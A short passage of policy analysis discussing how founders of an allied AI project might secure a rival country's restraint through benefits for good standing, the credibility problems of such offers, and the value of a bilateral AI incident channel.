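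The founders of an allied project could manage without the rival's membership, money or vote, but they would still need it not to steal the weights, attack the data centres or train unsafe models of its own. Forethought's plan tries to secure this restraint by offering benefits to countries in good standing. To qualify, the rival would have to stop its largest training runs, but it would not have to join anything or accept anyone's authority over its other work, so it would avoid most of the loss of status.

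The old complaint returns in a milder form, though, because the same 67% could decide at any time that the rival was no longer in good standing, and by then the rival would have given up the programme that protected it. To make the offer credible, the founders could let the rival keep its chips and data centres intact while it held back, so that it could resume if they broke their word. But this would leave the founders less safe if the rival broke the agreement.

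The incident channel agreed in September would be useful whatever the founders decided. Both governments can use it without revealing their models or giving up their programmes, so it requires much less trust than membership. Triolo thinks it could remain useful in periods of tension, and that its survival will depend on how well both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange.
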